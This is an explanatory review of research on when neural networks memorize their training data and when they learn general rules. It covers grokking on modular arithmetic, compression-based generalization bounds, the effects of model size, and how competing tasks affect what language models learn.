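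These results matter more for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Language models are far from the peak during pretraining, but a large model may have more than enough capacity to fit a small fine-tuning dataset.

### What a compression bound guarantees

Under some conditions, a short description does come with a guarantee. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, start from a standard result. For error rates, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

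error on new cases − error on training cases ≤ √((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of independently drawn training examples, and B is the number of bits that describe the trained model in a code chosen before anyone saw the data.

Suppose a learner trains on 3,000 random sums modulo 113 and gets them all right. If it has learned the 104-bit rule, the formula guarantees with 99% confidence that it will get at most 11% of new sums wrong. If it has stored the 3,000 answers instead, B is at least 20,000 and the limit is about 150%, which guarantees nothing. The limit depends on the length of the description, so a billion-parameter network would get the same guarantee as the rule if someone could compress it to 104 bits.

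Real language models don't compress nearly that far. According to Finzi and colleagues, earlier bounds that treated whole documents as single examples required compressing models more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded their performance. Their own bound works token by token. They applied it to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at the point where each model had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They left out the largest model because rounding it to 4 bits per parameter degraded its performance too much.

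In a typical worked example, the loss on new tokens exceeds the training loss by at most about 2.6 bits per token. The training loss is about 2.9 bits, and random guessing would give a loss of 15.6 bits. The bound on new tokens is loose, but it rules out a model that has only memorized its training text and guesses randomly on new text.

The bound improved as the models grew because larger models lost less from rounding and their loss varied less from token to token. Both effects are small terms in the bound. The largest term, which depends on the number of bits in the model per training token, stayed level because the data grew along with the models.

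Finzi and colleagues argue that even this term should eventually shrink. To estimate the information in a model without counting parameters, they imagine a sender and a receiver with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token with the network, both networks train on that token, and the process repeats through the whole dataset. The full message conveys the data and lets the receiver rebuild the trained model. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the same data with the trained model from the length of the message gives an estimate of the information in the model. This estimate grew roughly with the square root of the parameter count, so larger models held less information per parameter. For the models tested, however, this method gave a weaker bound than counting 4 bits per parameter, and the researchers expect it to give a better one only at around 20 billion parameters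 or more.

None of this shows that size alone improves generalization, since the larger models also trained on more text. Finzi and colleagues point out that their bounds would be tighter with fewer parameters per token, which favours small models. But the bounds limit only the gap between a model's prediction error on its training text and on new text, and a small model can have a narrow gap because it predicts both poorly. They also cover only the prediction of single tokens in text like the training data, so they don't apply to a harmful request disguised in a form absent from that data.

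### Gwern's case for very large networks

Gwern cites the brain's size against Patel and Karpathy's suggestion that people find patterns because they are bad at memorizing. By a very loose estimate that Gwern quotes, the brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, compared with about 0.1 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-3. If that is even roughly right, people do not forget for lack of capacity.

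Gwern proposes building a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and perhaps more than 100 trillion, and training it on only about 100 million words of varied, heavily filtered text. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, would repeatedly rise to high values and fall again. The large steps should keep destroying memorized details, which depend on precise parameter settings, while general rules should survive because they work across a wider range of settings. The network's enormous size is meant to give training a smooth path between solutions. Once the network had found the rules, developers could prune it to a much smaller one.

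This separates the capacity needed to store a rule from the capacity needed to find it, which the simple storage argument leaves out. A small network might be able to run an algorithm that it would never discover by itself. Gwern also speculates that a very large model trained on a lot of text about morality would learn the values behind the text instead of a patchwork of fragments. This is the optimistic prediction about safety training, applied to very large models instead of small ones.

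There is little evidence for this hypothesis, which Gwern rates "unlikely", and he reports essentially no research on language models of the proposed size. Existing language models memorize more as they grow, so the hypothesis holds only if the unusual training changes this. As support, Gwern cites 2025 work by Kim and colleagues on learning from limited text, whose findings also support using larger models and strong measures against overfitting. The idea could be tested with less compute by training small models this way on arithmetic and checking whether they improve faster on the hardest problems.

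### Other sources of pressure

A size limit is thus one possible source of pressure towards rules, and trainers can apply others without changing the size at all. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues trained one network design with different aids:

| Aids during training | Correct on new images |
|---|---|
| None | 59.80% |
| Weight decay only | 67.18% |
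| Altered copies of the images only | 72.95% |
| Both, plus dropout | 77.84% |

Weight decay, which also encourages grokking, penalizes large parameter values. Altered copies of training images, such as random crops or changes in brightness, add variety, so memorizing exact pixels is less useful. These copies helped more than weight decay did, though they are only a substitute for varied new data. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Arpit and colleagues found that it could hinder the memorization of random labels without reducing accuracy on real ones.

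These aids discourage memorization but don't prevent it. With both weight decay and dropout, the ImageNet network still learned 91% of more than a million random labels. A small enough network could not have done that, however it was trained. A size limit is therefore a stronger barrier to memorization than these aids, but it can also leave a network too small to find or hold the rule. Showing that a model generalizes because it is small therefore requires comparing models of different sizes trained the same way on the same data.

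## Memorizing and rule learning at different model sizes

Arithmetic on a clock works well for comparing model sizes because researchers know the rule and can list every case in a table. They can train networks of many sizes on the same part of the table, then test them on the rest to see which ones learned the rule. They can also track each network during training to see whether it memorized before it generalized.

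### Success long after memorization

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of this kind. One table covered division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so it could learn that 12 follows 11 only from the equations. The network was trained on half of the 9,312 equations and tested on the other half.

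The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the unseen equations before step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 10,000 would have correctly concluded that the network had, at that point, memorized its data.

Limited capacity cannot explain the later change. The network had about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that represent the symbols. At 0.78 bits per parameter, the lower figure from the random-data measurements, it could have stored about 310,000 bits, ten times the roughly 31,000 bits in the training answers.

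Accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose more or less together when there were plenty of training equations, but the delay between them grew quickly as the training set shrank. For a table of ways to reorder five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most of the alternatives they tried.

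Some networks did not learn a rule that fits on one line. For the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, training on as much as 95% of the table produced no generalization within 100,000 steps.

Grokking, in which a model generalizes long after it has memorized its training data, can occur outside arithmetic and can be avoided within it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. They attribute it to a mismatch between the parameter magnitudes that suit the training data and those that suit new cases.

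### The rule that the network found

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. Its dimensions imply roughly 226,000 parameters. At 0.78 bits per parameter, that is enough to store the full 87,000-bit addition table twice. The researchers trained the model on 30% of the table. It fitted those sums quickly and generalized after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

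Its method treats addition as rotation. Imagine a dial on which the number a stands for a turn of a/113 of a full circle. Turning by a and then by b gives the turn for a + b, and going past the top of the dial subtracts 113 automatically. The network used five such dials that ran at different speeds. On a dial of frequency k, the number a stands for k × a/113 of a circle, and the five frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With w = 2πk/113 for each dial, the calculation runs as follows:

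1. The network looks up the position of each input on the dial, in the form of a cosine and a sine: cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second.
2. It multiplies and combines these to get the position of the sum, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c from 0 to 112, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.
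4. It adds up the results from the five dials and picks the answer with the highest total.

For example, 100 + 50 is 37 on this clock. Since 150 − 37 is exactly 113, the answer 37 corresponds to a whole number of turns on every dial and scores 1 on each, or 5 in total if the dials count equally. The wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 on the dial of frequency 14, nearly as high as the right answer. But it scores −0.99 on the dial of frequency 35 and −0.42 on the dial of frequency 52, so its total over the five dials is only about 1.4.

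To check that the network depended on these waves, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from its outputs, and performance fell to chance. When they kept only those frequencies, the network's loss fell by 70%.

Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could look for it earlier in training, when test accuracy was still poor. The network memorized the training answers during the first 1,400 epochs. From then until about epoch 9,400, the rotation method grew steadily while test loss stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only after that, when weight decay removed the memorized answers, so the sudden improvement came from a rule the network had been building for thousands of epochs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of tracking a hidden mechanism this way.

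This gives some support to Karpathy's suspicion that memorized material gets in the way, since the stored answers hid a working rule. But weight decay fixed the problem without any change in the network's size.

### Why training gives up the memorized answers

A network that already gets every training example right seems to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, found the reason in the two parts of the quantity that training reduces:

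total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and α sets the strength of weight decay. The prediction loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right answers, which usually requires larger parameters. Weight decay pushes the parameters toward zero.

Suppose the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both produce the right answers on the training data, one by memorizing them and the other by computing them with a general rule. The more efficient circuit reaches the same confidence with smaller parameters, so training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the other. Grokking happens if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. If the network learned both equally fast, it would generalize without a delay.

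Which of the two circuits is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to change for nearly every added example, and each change makes it less efficient, while the general circuit already handles the new example. For illustration, if storing each sum took one unit and the rule took 1,500 units, memorizing would be more efficient for a thousand sums, but the rule would be more efficient for two thousand. The critical dataset size is the point at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

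Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels so that they could only memorize, and the parameters these networks needed for a given level of confidence grew with the dataset. Dataset size didn't affect the parameters needed by networks that used only the rotation method.

The researchers then predicted a behavior that nobody had reported, which they call ungrokking. If a network that has mastered the whole table continues training on only a small part of it, below the critical size, memorizing again becomes more efficient than using the rule, and the network should lose the rule. When they tested this, accuracy on the rest of the table fell to nearly zero, even though the continued training included no new examples. As they also predicted, the strength of weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy.

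Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above the estimated critical size, at least six networks ended up solving only some of the unseen sums, including one that solved 83%.

These results are strong because the predictions came before the experiments. The account's main weakness is that it depends on weight decay, whereas the million-step run on division used none. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suspect that training without weight decay still favors small parameters, but more weakly. The account also requires a clear gap between the memorizing circuit and the general one. The researchers expect language to involve many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies, so there may be no single critical size.

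In this account, training favors solutions whose parameters have smaller magnitudes. This works much like favoring a shorter description length, since a rule is preferred once the list of answers it replaces is long enough. The number of parameters doesn't affect this preference, so a network with plenty of room to memorize can still replace its stored answers with a rule.

### Larger and smaller networks on the same table

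In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) were the first to show that changing a model's size can produce the same sequence as changing its training time. They trained two-layer transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps each. As width increased, test loss fell, rose around the point where the networks could fit their training data, and then fell again. The middle-sized networks had memorized the training data, while the larger ones had learned the rule.

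Davies and colleagues attribute this to networks learning different patterns at different speeds. On this table, a network first learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which is easy to learn and always true. It then memorizes individual entries, and finally learns the pattern that covers the whole table.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, studied how the critical dataset size depends on model size. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with widths from 4 to 100 and 11 seeds for each setting. Smaller networks needed more data to learn the rule. A network of width 64, which in the usual layout has roughly 64,000 parameters, got nearly all unseen sums right after training on 3,000 examples. A network of width 32, with roughly 20,000 parameters, needed 4,000 examples.

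With 2,600 examples, networks with widths of 24 to 40 only memorized and failed on all unseen sums, while narrower and wider networks generalized partially. This dip in performance was much milder with 3,000 examples and disappeared with 4,000 or 5,000, where larger networks did better. It returned with a harder rule, (a + b)² modulo 113, on which networks of width 24 trained on 3,000 examples scored zero on unseen cases.

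The narrowest networks come closest to supporting the claim that limited capacity forces generalization. At width 8, with fewer than 3,000 parameters, a network could not store 3,000 sums. It memorized some, stalled, and then began to generalize, which improved its accuracy on both the training sums and unseen ones. Huang and colleagues found that the overall size of its parameters rose as it generalized, whereas in grokking it falls. This suggests that the narrow network generalized because it needed the rule to fit more of its data, while the wider networks had already fitted theirs and were moving to a solution with smaller parameters. However, the narrow networks generalized only partly, and whether they did so at all depended on the random seed.

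Huang and colleagues also trained networks on two tasks at once, mixing 3,000 sums with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions that had random answers, which a network can only memorize. These networks got almost none of the unseen sums right until they had roughly 100 million parameters, about 1,570 times as many as a network that could learn addition when it was the only task. The researchers argue that a network needs far more capacity than its data require before it has parameters to spare for learning the rule. In support of this, they found that giving the two tasks separate parameters reduced the size needed.

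Their explanation is incomplete, because doubling the number of random answers hardly changed the size at which networks learned to add. If capacity were the only constraint, the networks should have needed to be larger. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason to be less optimistic about small models. Language models also have to learn rules and arbitrary facts together, and in this experiment the arbitrary facts kept the smaller networks from learning the rule.

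### Measuring the two speeds

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Yiding Song and Hanming Ye of Harvard asked at what size networks start to memorize before they generalize. They used two-layer transformers with widths from 10 to 1,000 (about 5,600 to 32 million parameters). The main task was division modulo each of the ten primes from 97 to 139, and the networks trained on half of each division table. They trained ten networks with different seeds for each combination of width and prime.

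A plausible guess is that memorizing first begins as soon as a network has room for the training data. To test it, Song and Ye needed each network's capacity, which they estimated at 0.785 bits per parameter with the random-data method of Morris and colleagues. They then defined the capacity fraction as

f = K / (C · P)

where K is the information in the training answers in bits, C is 0.785 and P is the number of parameters. With a modulus of 113, the training half contains 6,328 equations, or about 43,000 bits. A network of 55,000 parameters would be just large enough to store them, so its f is 1. A network with twice as many parameters has an f of one half.

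They also measured memorization time and generalization time, both in epochs. Memorization time is how long a network takes to get 99% of a random dataset right, when that dataset contains as much information as the real one. Random answers follow no rule, so the network has to memorize them. Generalization time is how long a network of the same size takes to get 99% of the unseen divisions right.

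Memorization time depended mostly on the capacity fraction. Across all ten primes and many widths, the measurements fell roughly on one curve:

memorization time ≈ 12 · exp(11 f)

By this formula, a network takes about 190 epochs to memorize data that fills a quarter of its capacity. A network half that size, where the same data fills half the capacity, takes about 3,100. Halving the parameters therefore makes memorization about 16 times slower, even though both networks have more than enough capacity.

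The formula probably understates the effect for crowded networks, because the fit leaves out runs that had not finished after 5,000 epochs. Song and Ye extended a few runs on random data matched to the modulus of 113, with two seeds at each width:

| Width | Parameters | Capacity fraction | Epochs to memorize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92,000 | 0.60 | Not finished after 30,000 |
| 56 | 114,000 | 0.49 | 10,416 and 11,724 |
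| 64 | 146,000 | 0.38 | 814 on average |
| 216 | 1.5 million | 0.04 | 17 on average |

At a capacity fraction of 0.49, the formula gives about 2,700 epochs, a quarter of what the two networks needed. In practice, then, a network can be unable to memorize a dataset that would fill just over half its measured capacity.

Song and Ye suggest that crowding slows memorization because examples share parameters, so a correction for one example disturbs others and training has to undo part of it. In an idealized version, each stored example blocks c of the P directions in which the parameters could move. An update then keeps, on average, a share 1 − c/P of its squared length for every stored example. After n examples, the share that remains is

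(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ exp(−nc/P)

If progress slows in proportion, the time needed grows as exp(nc/P). This has the same form as the measured curve, because n/P is proportional to the capacity fraction. With c set to one less than the number of possible answers, the exponent is between 11.6 and 15.4, close to the measured 11. However, this comparison was made after seeing the data, and the number of directions an example blocks in a real transformer was not measured.

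### Where memorizing starts to win

The smallest networks trained on the division tables underfitted, with low accuracy on both seen and unseen equations. Somewhat larger ones generalized immediately, so their accuracy on the training set and on unseen equations rose together. The largest ones fitted the training set first and generalized later.

For several primes, including 113 and 139, the first networks to master the task had slightly fewer parameters than they would have needed to store the training answers. They must have found a more compact solution than storing every answer, which is good evidence that a network can learn a rule when it is too small to memorize the answers.

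Some networks still generalized immediately when they were well past the size needed to memorize the answers, so the guess about room was wrong. With a modulus of 107, networks of width 62 had about 137,000 parameters and nearly three times the capacity they needed for memorizing, yet at least one of the ten generalized without delay. At width 64, all ten had a delay.

The relative speed of the two processes mattered more. In the smaller networks, the generalization time was shorter than the memorization time, so they learned the rule before they could have memorized the answers. Both times were shorter in larger networks, but memorization time fell much more, and at some size the two became equal. Song and Ye compared this crossing point with the smallest network size at which all ten seeds showed a delay. Across the ten primes, the rank correlation between the two sizes was 0.988, where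 1 would mean exactly the same order. The delay began at a size about 32% below the crossing point. The crossing point also predicted where the delay began better than either the modulus or the estimated capacity alone.

Part of this agreement comes from how the study measures the generalization time and the delay. Both depend on when the same network succeeds on unseen equations, so the crossing point is not a fully independent forecast.

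The word "grokking" also covers much shorter delays here than in the original experiment, where networks took about a thousand times as long to master the unseen equations as the training ones. Song and Ye count any delay, even of one epoch, as long as all ten networks show it. With a modulus of 113 and a width of 64, the shortest delay among the ten was 3 epochs, while memorizing the equivalent random data took 814 epochs. A network that masters the training equations only 3 epochs before the unseen ones has probably not memorized the whole list. Near the onset of grokking, accuracy on the training and unseen equations rises almost together, with training accuracy slightly ahead.

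Larger networks found the rule in fewer epochs, at least in the range where the researchers fitted their formulas. In that range, generalization time fell to a little under half with each doubling of the parameter count. Larger networks were slower to find the rule only relative to how fast they memorized. At the greatest widths, learning slowed again for both seen and unseen equations.

The calibration does not carry over between settings. On addition and multiplication, the delay began at a size about 60% below the crossing point instead of 32%, and the gap also changed with weight decay and learning rate. There were too few usable comparisons to show whether the number of layers or the scale of the starting parameters also affects it. Song and Ye acknowledge these limits, along with their small sample of ten primes and their restriction to modular arithmetic. They also note that a network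 may be memorizing during the generalization time, so the two processes are not fully separate.

### How the amount of data changes the result

The number of equations in the table grows with the square of the modulus. From their formulas for the two times, Song and Ye predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no network of any size would consistently memorize the table before finding the rule. A network large enough to memorize such a table quickly would also find the rule quickly. The uncertainty range was wide, from 149 to 193.

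The trend held, but the boundary was not exactly 168. Five of the networks' sizes still showed consistent delays above it, at moduli of 173, 181 and 191. None of the sizes tested showed consistent delays at 193, 197 or 199, although individual networks could still lag slightly. For example, with a modulus of 197 and a width of 316, eight of ten networks had delays of one or two epochs.

They then kept the modulus at 197 and reduced the share of the table in the training set from 50% to 40%, 30% and 25%. Consistent delays returned, starting at about 760,000, 214,000 and 107,000 parameters respectively, so smaller networks memorized first when there was less training data.

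This helps to explain an apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues, whose smaller networks needed more data to learn the rule and sometimes only memorized. Those failures occurred with 2,600 examples, or 20% of the table. Song and Ye used half of the table in their main experiments, which was enough for small networks to find the rule before they could memorize. Huang's networks stopped failing this way once they had 4,000 examples, or 31%. The two studies used different tasks and numbers of layers, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable, but both suggest that a small network needs enough examples of the rule before its size becomes an advantage.

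In these experiments, small size favors rules mainly by slowing memorization, and the size of the slowdown depends on how full the network would be. This makes it doubtful that the same effect helps in fine-tuning. Memorizing 100,000 safety verdicts would fill only about 0.0001 of the billion-parameter model's capacity, which by the formula would slow memorization by roughly a tenth of a percent. The slowdown would be about fourfold if only a thousandth of the capacity were left free. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula comes from arithmetic networks trained from scratch.

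## What small language models keep and what they lose

The networks in the arithmetic experiments had one table to learn. A language model learns spelling, grammar, facts and many other skills from the same text, all of which compete for the same parameters. Two recent studies found conflicting effects of model size. In one, only the smallest network solved sums that were not in its training data, while in the other, only the larger models learned rules that were rare in their training text.

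### Single-digit sums and fifty capitals

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained four transformers to add and subtract single digits, reading and writing one character at a time. They trained the networks on 196 of the 200 possible problems and held back the four that pair 5 with 7 (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5). In a separate experiment, they trained networks of the same four designs on 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y". A country's name rarely reveals its capital, so a network has to memorize the capitals.

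| Parameters (arithmetic) | Addition and subtraction | Held-out trials solved | Capitals recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 100% | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The larger networks scored 98% because they got everything right except the held-out problems. The networks for the capitals had slightly more parameters (1,930 for the smallest) because the sentences use more characters.

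Barron and White conclude that a network too small to memorize its training data has to learn the structure behind them. Storage estimates suggest a slightly different reason, which is that the smallest network could have memorized the answers, but only very slowly. Additions and subtractions each have 19 possible answers, so each answer takes at most 4.2 bits and all 196 take about 830 bits. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the smallest network could hold about 1,100 bits. The answers would have filled some 70% of that capacity, and in the division experiments memorizing became extremely slow well before networks were that full. The same answers would have filled only 20% of the network with 5,260 parameters. The rate of 0.78 comes from other networks, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

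The evidence is thin. The 40 trials are four problems asked ten times each, and all four involve the same two digits. Barron and White tested each network every 250 steps, about 120 times in a run, on a set that included the held-out problems, and they reported its best result. The smallest network got all four answers right at once several times, and the larger networks never did in as many tests, so the contrast is probably real. But because the best result was picked from so many tests, 40 out of 40 overstates how reliably the small network answered correctly. Barron and White chose its size because it was the narrowest network that could learn the arithmetic. They report no repeat runs from other random starting points.

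The largest network also trained at a thousandth of the others' learning rate and with different weight decay and dropout. Matching the weight decay and dropout did not change the pattern. The learning rate might still explain the largest network's failure, but not the failures of the two middle networks, which trained at the same rate as the smallest.

The small network's skill was also narrow. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single-digit numbers, it got none of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. This was a harsh test, since the network had never seen a two-digit number in a question, but someone who knows how to add can also add numbers above 9. The network may have learned that the answer to 5 + 7 lies between the answers to 5 + 6 and 5 + 8, which is enough to fill a gap in the addition table but not to extend it. Barron and White call the result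 narrow extrapolation rather than generalization.

The larger networks plausibly failed because the list was so short. According to the circuit-efficiency account, memorizing is more efficient than learning a rule until there are enough examples, and 196 is very few. With so few, training would not push a network with spare capacity to give up its stored answers. Barron and White trained their largest network for 1.5 million steps to see whether it would grok, and it never solved a held-out problem.

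They then trained the networks on the sums and the capitals together, and no network of any size solved a held-out problem. The smallest, now with 2,140 parameters, fell to 31% on addition and 39% on subtraction, and recalled 2% of the capitals. The two largest memorized both lists. The remaining network, with 6,640 parameters, recalled 88% of the capitals and got 95% of the additions and 97% of the subtractions right, so it lost a little of each list. If limited capacity forced networks to generalize, this one should have learned the rule for the sums, which would have freed some room for capitals. A language model always has facts to learn alongside its skills, so this mixed experiment is closer to its situation than the sums alone.

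### How tasks compete for room

The opposing study starts from a regularity in how language models improve. Their average prediction error roughly follows

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and L₀ is the error that no model could avoid. More data can shrink the last term to nothing, but the middle term depends only on the model's size. Jing Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, put α at about 0.46. At that value, a model with a tenth of the parameters has a middle term 2.9 times as large, however long it trains. The researchers infer that a large model learns parts of its data that a small one never will. They acknowledge that the formula may not hold with unlimited data, so they treat this as a motivation and not a proof.

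To find out which parts a small model misses, they analysed a simple network that learns several tasks at once. It has a fixed number of slots, and each slot can hold one feature, meaning one property of the input that helps with a task. Every feature has a strength, which is the error the task suffers without it. If the network sees task k in a share π of its training data and the task's j-th feature has strength λ, the utility of that feature is

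utility = π(k) × λ(k, j)

Jing Huang and colleagues prove that a network with N slots reaches its lowest average error by keeping the N features with the highest utility. The total remaining error is the sum of the utilities of the features left out.

Suppose a common task makes up 70% of the data, a less common one 25% and a rare one 5%. Each has three features, with strengths 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The utilities are:

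| Task | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (70%) | 0.700 | 0.175 | 0.078 |
| Less common (25%) | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| Rare (5%) | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

A network with three slots keeps the features worth 0.700, 0.250 and 0.175. This removes 92% of the error on the common task, 73% on the less common one and none on the rare one. The rare task's first feature ranks sixth, so the network learns nothing about that task until it has six slots, when it has already learned the common task completely.

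Three slots would be enough to learn the rare task perfectly if the network trained on nothing else. The network fails because using a slot for the rare task would add more error on the other tasks than it would remove on the rare one. More data in the same proportions doesn't help, since it doesn't change which tasks benefit most from a slot. In simulations with 32 tasks, Jing Huang and colleagues found that training ten times longer brought no improvement.

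Giving the rare task a larger share of the data does help. If its share grew from 5% to about 16%, its first feature would move up to third place and fit into the three slots. Tripling the task's share would do as much for that feature as doubling the size of the network.

The order of learning also depends on a task's complexity. A task is complex in this model if the strengths of its features decline slowly, so that it needs many of them. When the researchers varied complexity as well as frequency, frequency alone no longer predicted the order, but utility still did. Some features of a rare task were learned before the weaker features of more common tasks.

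The theory assumes that no two tasks share a feature, which favours large models. Addition and subtraction, for instance, would have to occupy separate slots. Optimists about small models expect limited capacity to make a network reuse the same machinery for different examples, but the network in this theory can't reuse anything across tasks. The theory therefore describes what happens once a network has done all the sharing it can, and experiments on real text are needed to measure how much competition between tasks remains.

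### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes where training ends up. Jing Huang and colleagues also worked out how the rare task loses, using a network with a single slot and two tasks. The slot can point towards the common task's feature, towards the rare task's feature, or somewhere in between. Let θ be the angle by which it leans away from the common feature. Each training step on the common task changes the angle to

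θ − η · sin(2θ)

and each step on the rare task changes it to θ + η · sin(2θ), where η is the learning rate. For small angles, sin(2θ) is close to 2θ. With a learning rate of 0.01, a common step therefore shrinks the angle by 2% and a rare step enlarges it by 2%. If the network gets nineteen common examples for every rare one, about 69% of the angle is left after each round of twenty. What the network had learned about the rare task fades, and the next rare example has to start almost from nothing. With two slots, one settles on each task.

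Extra width protects the rare task in two ways. First, training on a common task changes the parameters only to correct remaining errors on that task, so once a network has learned the common tasks well, their updates are weak and disturb little else. Second, to keep a slot, the rare task's feature only has to be worth more than the least useful common feature that holds one. In the example above, that common feature is worth 0.175 in a network with three slots and 0.063 in one with five, both more than the rare task's 0.050. In a network with six slots, it is worth only 0.028, so the rare feature can stay.

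To separate forgetting from a lack of examples, the researchers withheld the rare task for a set number of steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so the total stayed the same. With gaps of 1,280 steps, narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept part of what they had learned each time and built on it.

A network learns a rule for a rare task from examples that arrive far apart, so it has to retain the early ones until the later ones arrive. Forgetting quickly, which Karpathy sees as an advantage people have over language models, would prevent it from learning the rule.

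### Rare rules in real pretraining

Jing Huang and colleagues then trained five versions of OLMo, an open family of language models, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The versions are named 4M to 4B, but they have about 7 million, 29 million, 371 million, 1.3 billion and 4.7 billion parameters. The researchers mixed into the text short examples of two tasks that could not have appeared elsewhere in the training data.

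The researchers picked 100 tokens at random and gave each a secret value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens appear in a row, followed by a word that shows whether the first has the lower value. For example, in "address analyze pony", "pony" stands for "true". In the addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two tokens' values modulo 100. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers trained on half of them and tested on the rest. No example reveals a token's value, so a model can answer for an unseen pair only if it has worked out the hidden order or arithmetic from the training pairs.

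The examples appeared at frequencies ranging from roughly a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the comparison task at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did. On the addition task, only the larger models grokked, and only at the higher frequencies. The larger models also did better on unseen pairs, so they were not simply better at storing the training pairs.

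The smaller models failed even though they had enough raw capacity. Answers to 5,000 additions take about 33,000 bits, and at 0.78 bits per parameter even the smallest OLMo model could hold more than 5 million bits. The rule for addition takes even less space. In the 2024 experiments by Huang, Hu and colleagues, a network with roughly 64,000 parameters learned addition modulo 113 when it had nothing else to learn. A model with a hundred times as many parameters can fail to learn a similar rule when it also has to learn English.

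Measurements inside the models support the overwriting explanation. The researchers measured whether training on ordinary text pushed the neurons that handle the comparison task along the direction that matters for that task, using a similarity score on which 0 means the two directions are unrelated. In the 29-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing what the model had learned about the task. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it averaged almost exactly 0. The models also learned the comparison task less well when the researchers spaced the examples further apart without changing their total number.

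This is better evidence than the arithmetic of 5 and 7 because it comes from realistic training, covers two tasks and thousands of unseen cases, and includes a test of the mechanism. But both tasks are artificial, and the researchers did not test very large models or extreme frequencies. All five models also used the same learning rate schedule, which may have suited some sizes better than others. Jing Huang and colleagues present their account as one of several complementary reasons why larger models learn more, alongside what a network can represent and how efficiently it uses its data.

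### Cases that no rule covers

A model also needs to remember single cases that follow no rule. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues mathematically that good performance on new cases can depend on this. Photographs of birds, for example, fall into many small groups, such as one species seen from behind or half hidden by leaves. A few groups are common and many are rare, so a training set will contain only one example of many of them.

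A learner can't tell from one example whether that example is a one-off that will never appear again or part of an uncommon group that will turn up in later tests. Memorizing a one-off is useless, but memorizing the label of an example from an uncommon group will help with the whole group. Since the two look the same, the best strategy is to memorize both.

Feldman measures memorization by asking what would happen if an example were missing:

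memorization of example i = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

This uses the same idea as counting bits, though the method differs, because an example scores high only if a model could not have predicted the answer from the rest of the data.

Feldman works through a case with 50,000 groups, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. The learner sees 50,000 examples with ten possible labels, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. The best possible learner mislabels about 15% of new cases. A learner that doesn't fit the single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher, so nearly a third of its errors come from not memorizing them.

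Limits on memorization also hurt some populations more than others. Feldman compares two populations, each with 5,000 groups. The first supplies 50,000 training examples and the second 10,000. If a learner can memorize an example only half the time, its error rises by about 1.5 percentage points on the first population and 3.5 on the second. Feldman cites later experiments by Sara Hooker and colleagues on compressed image networks, where the extra errors were concentrated on unusual examples.

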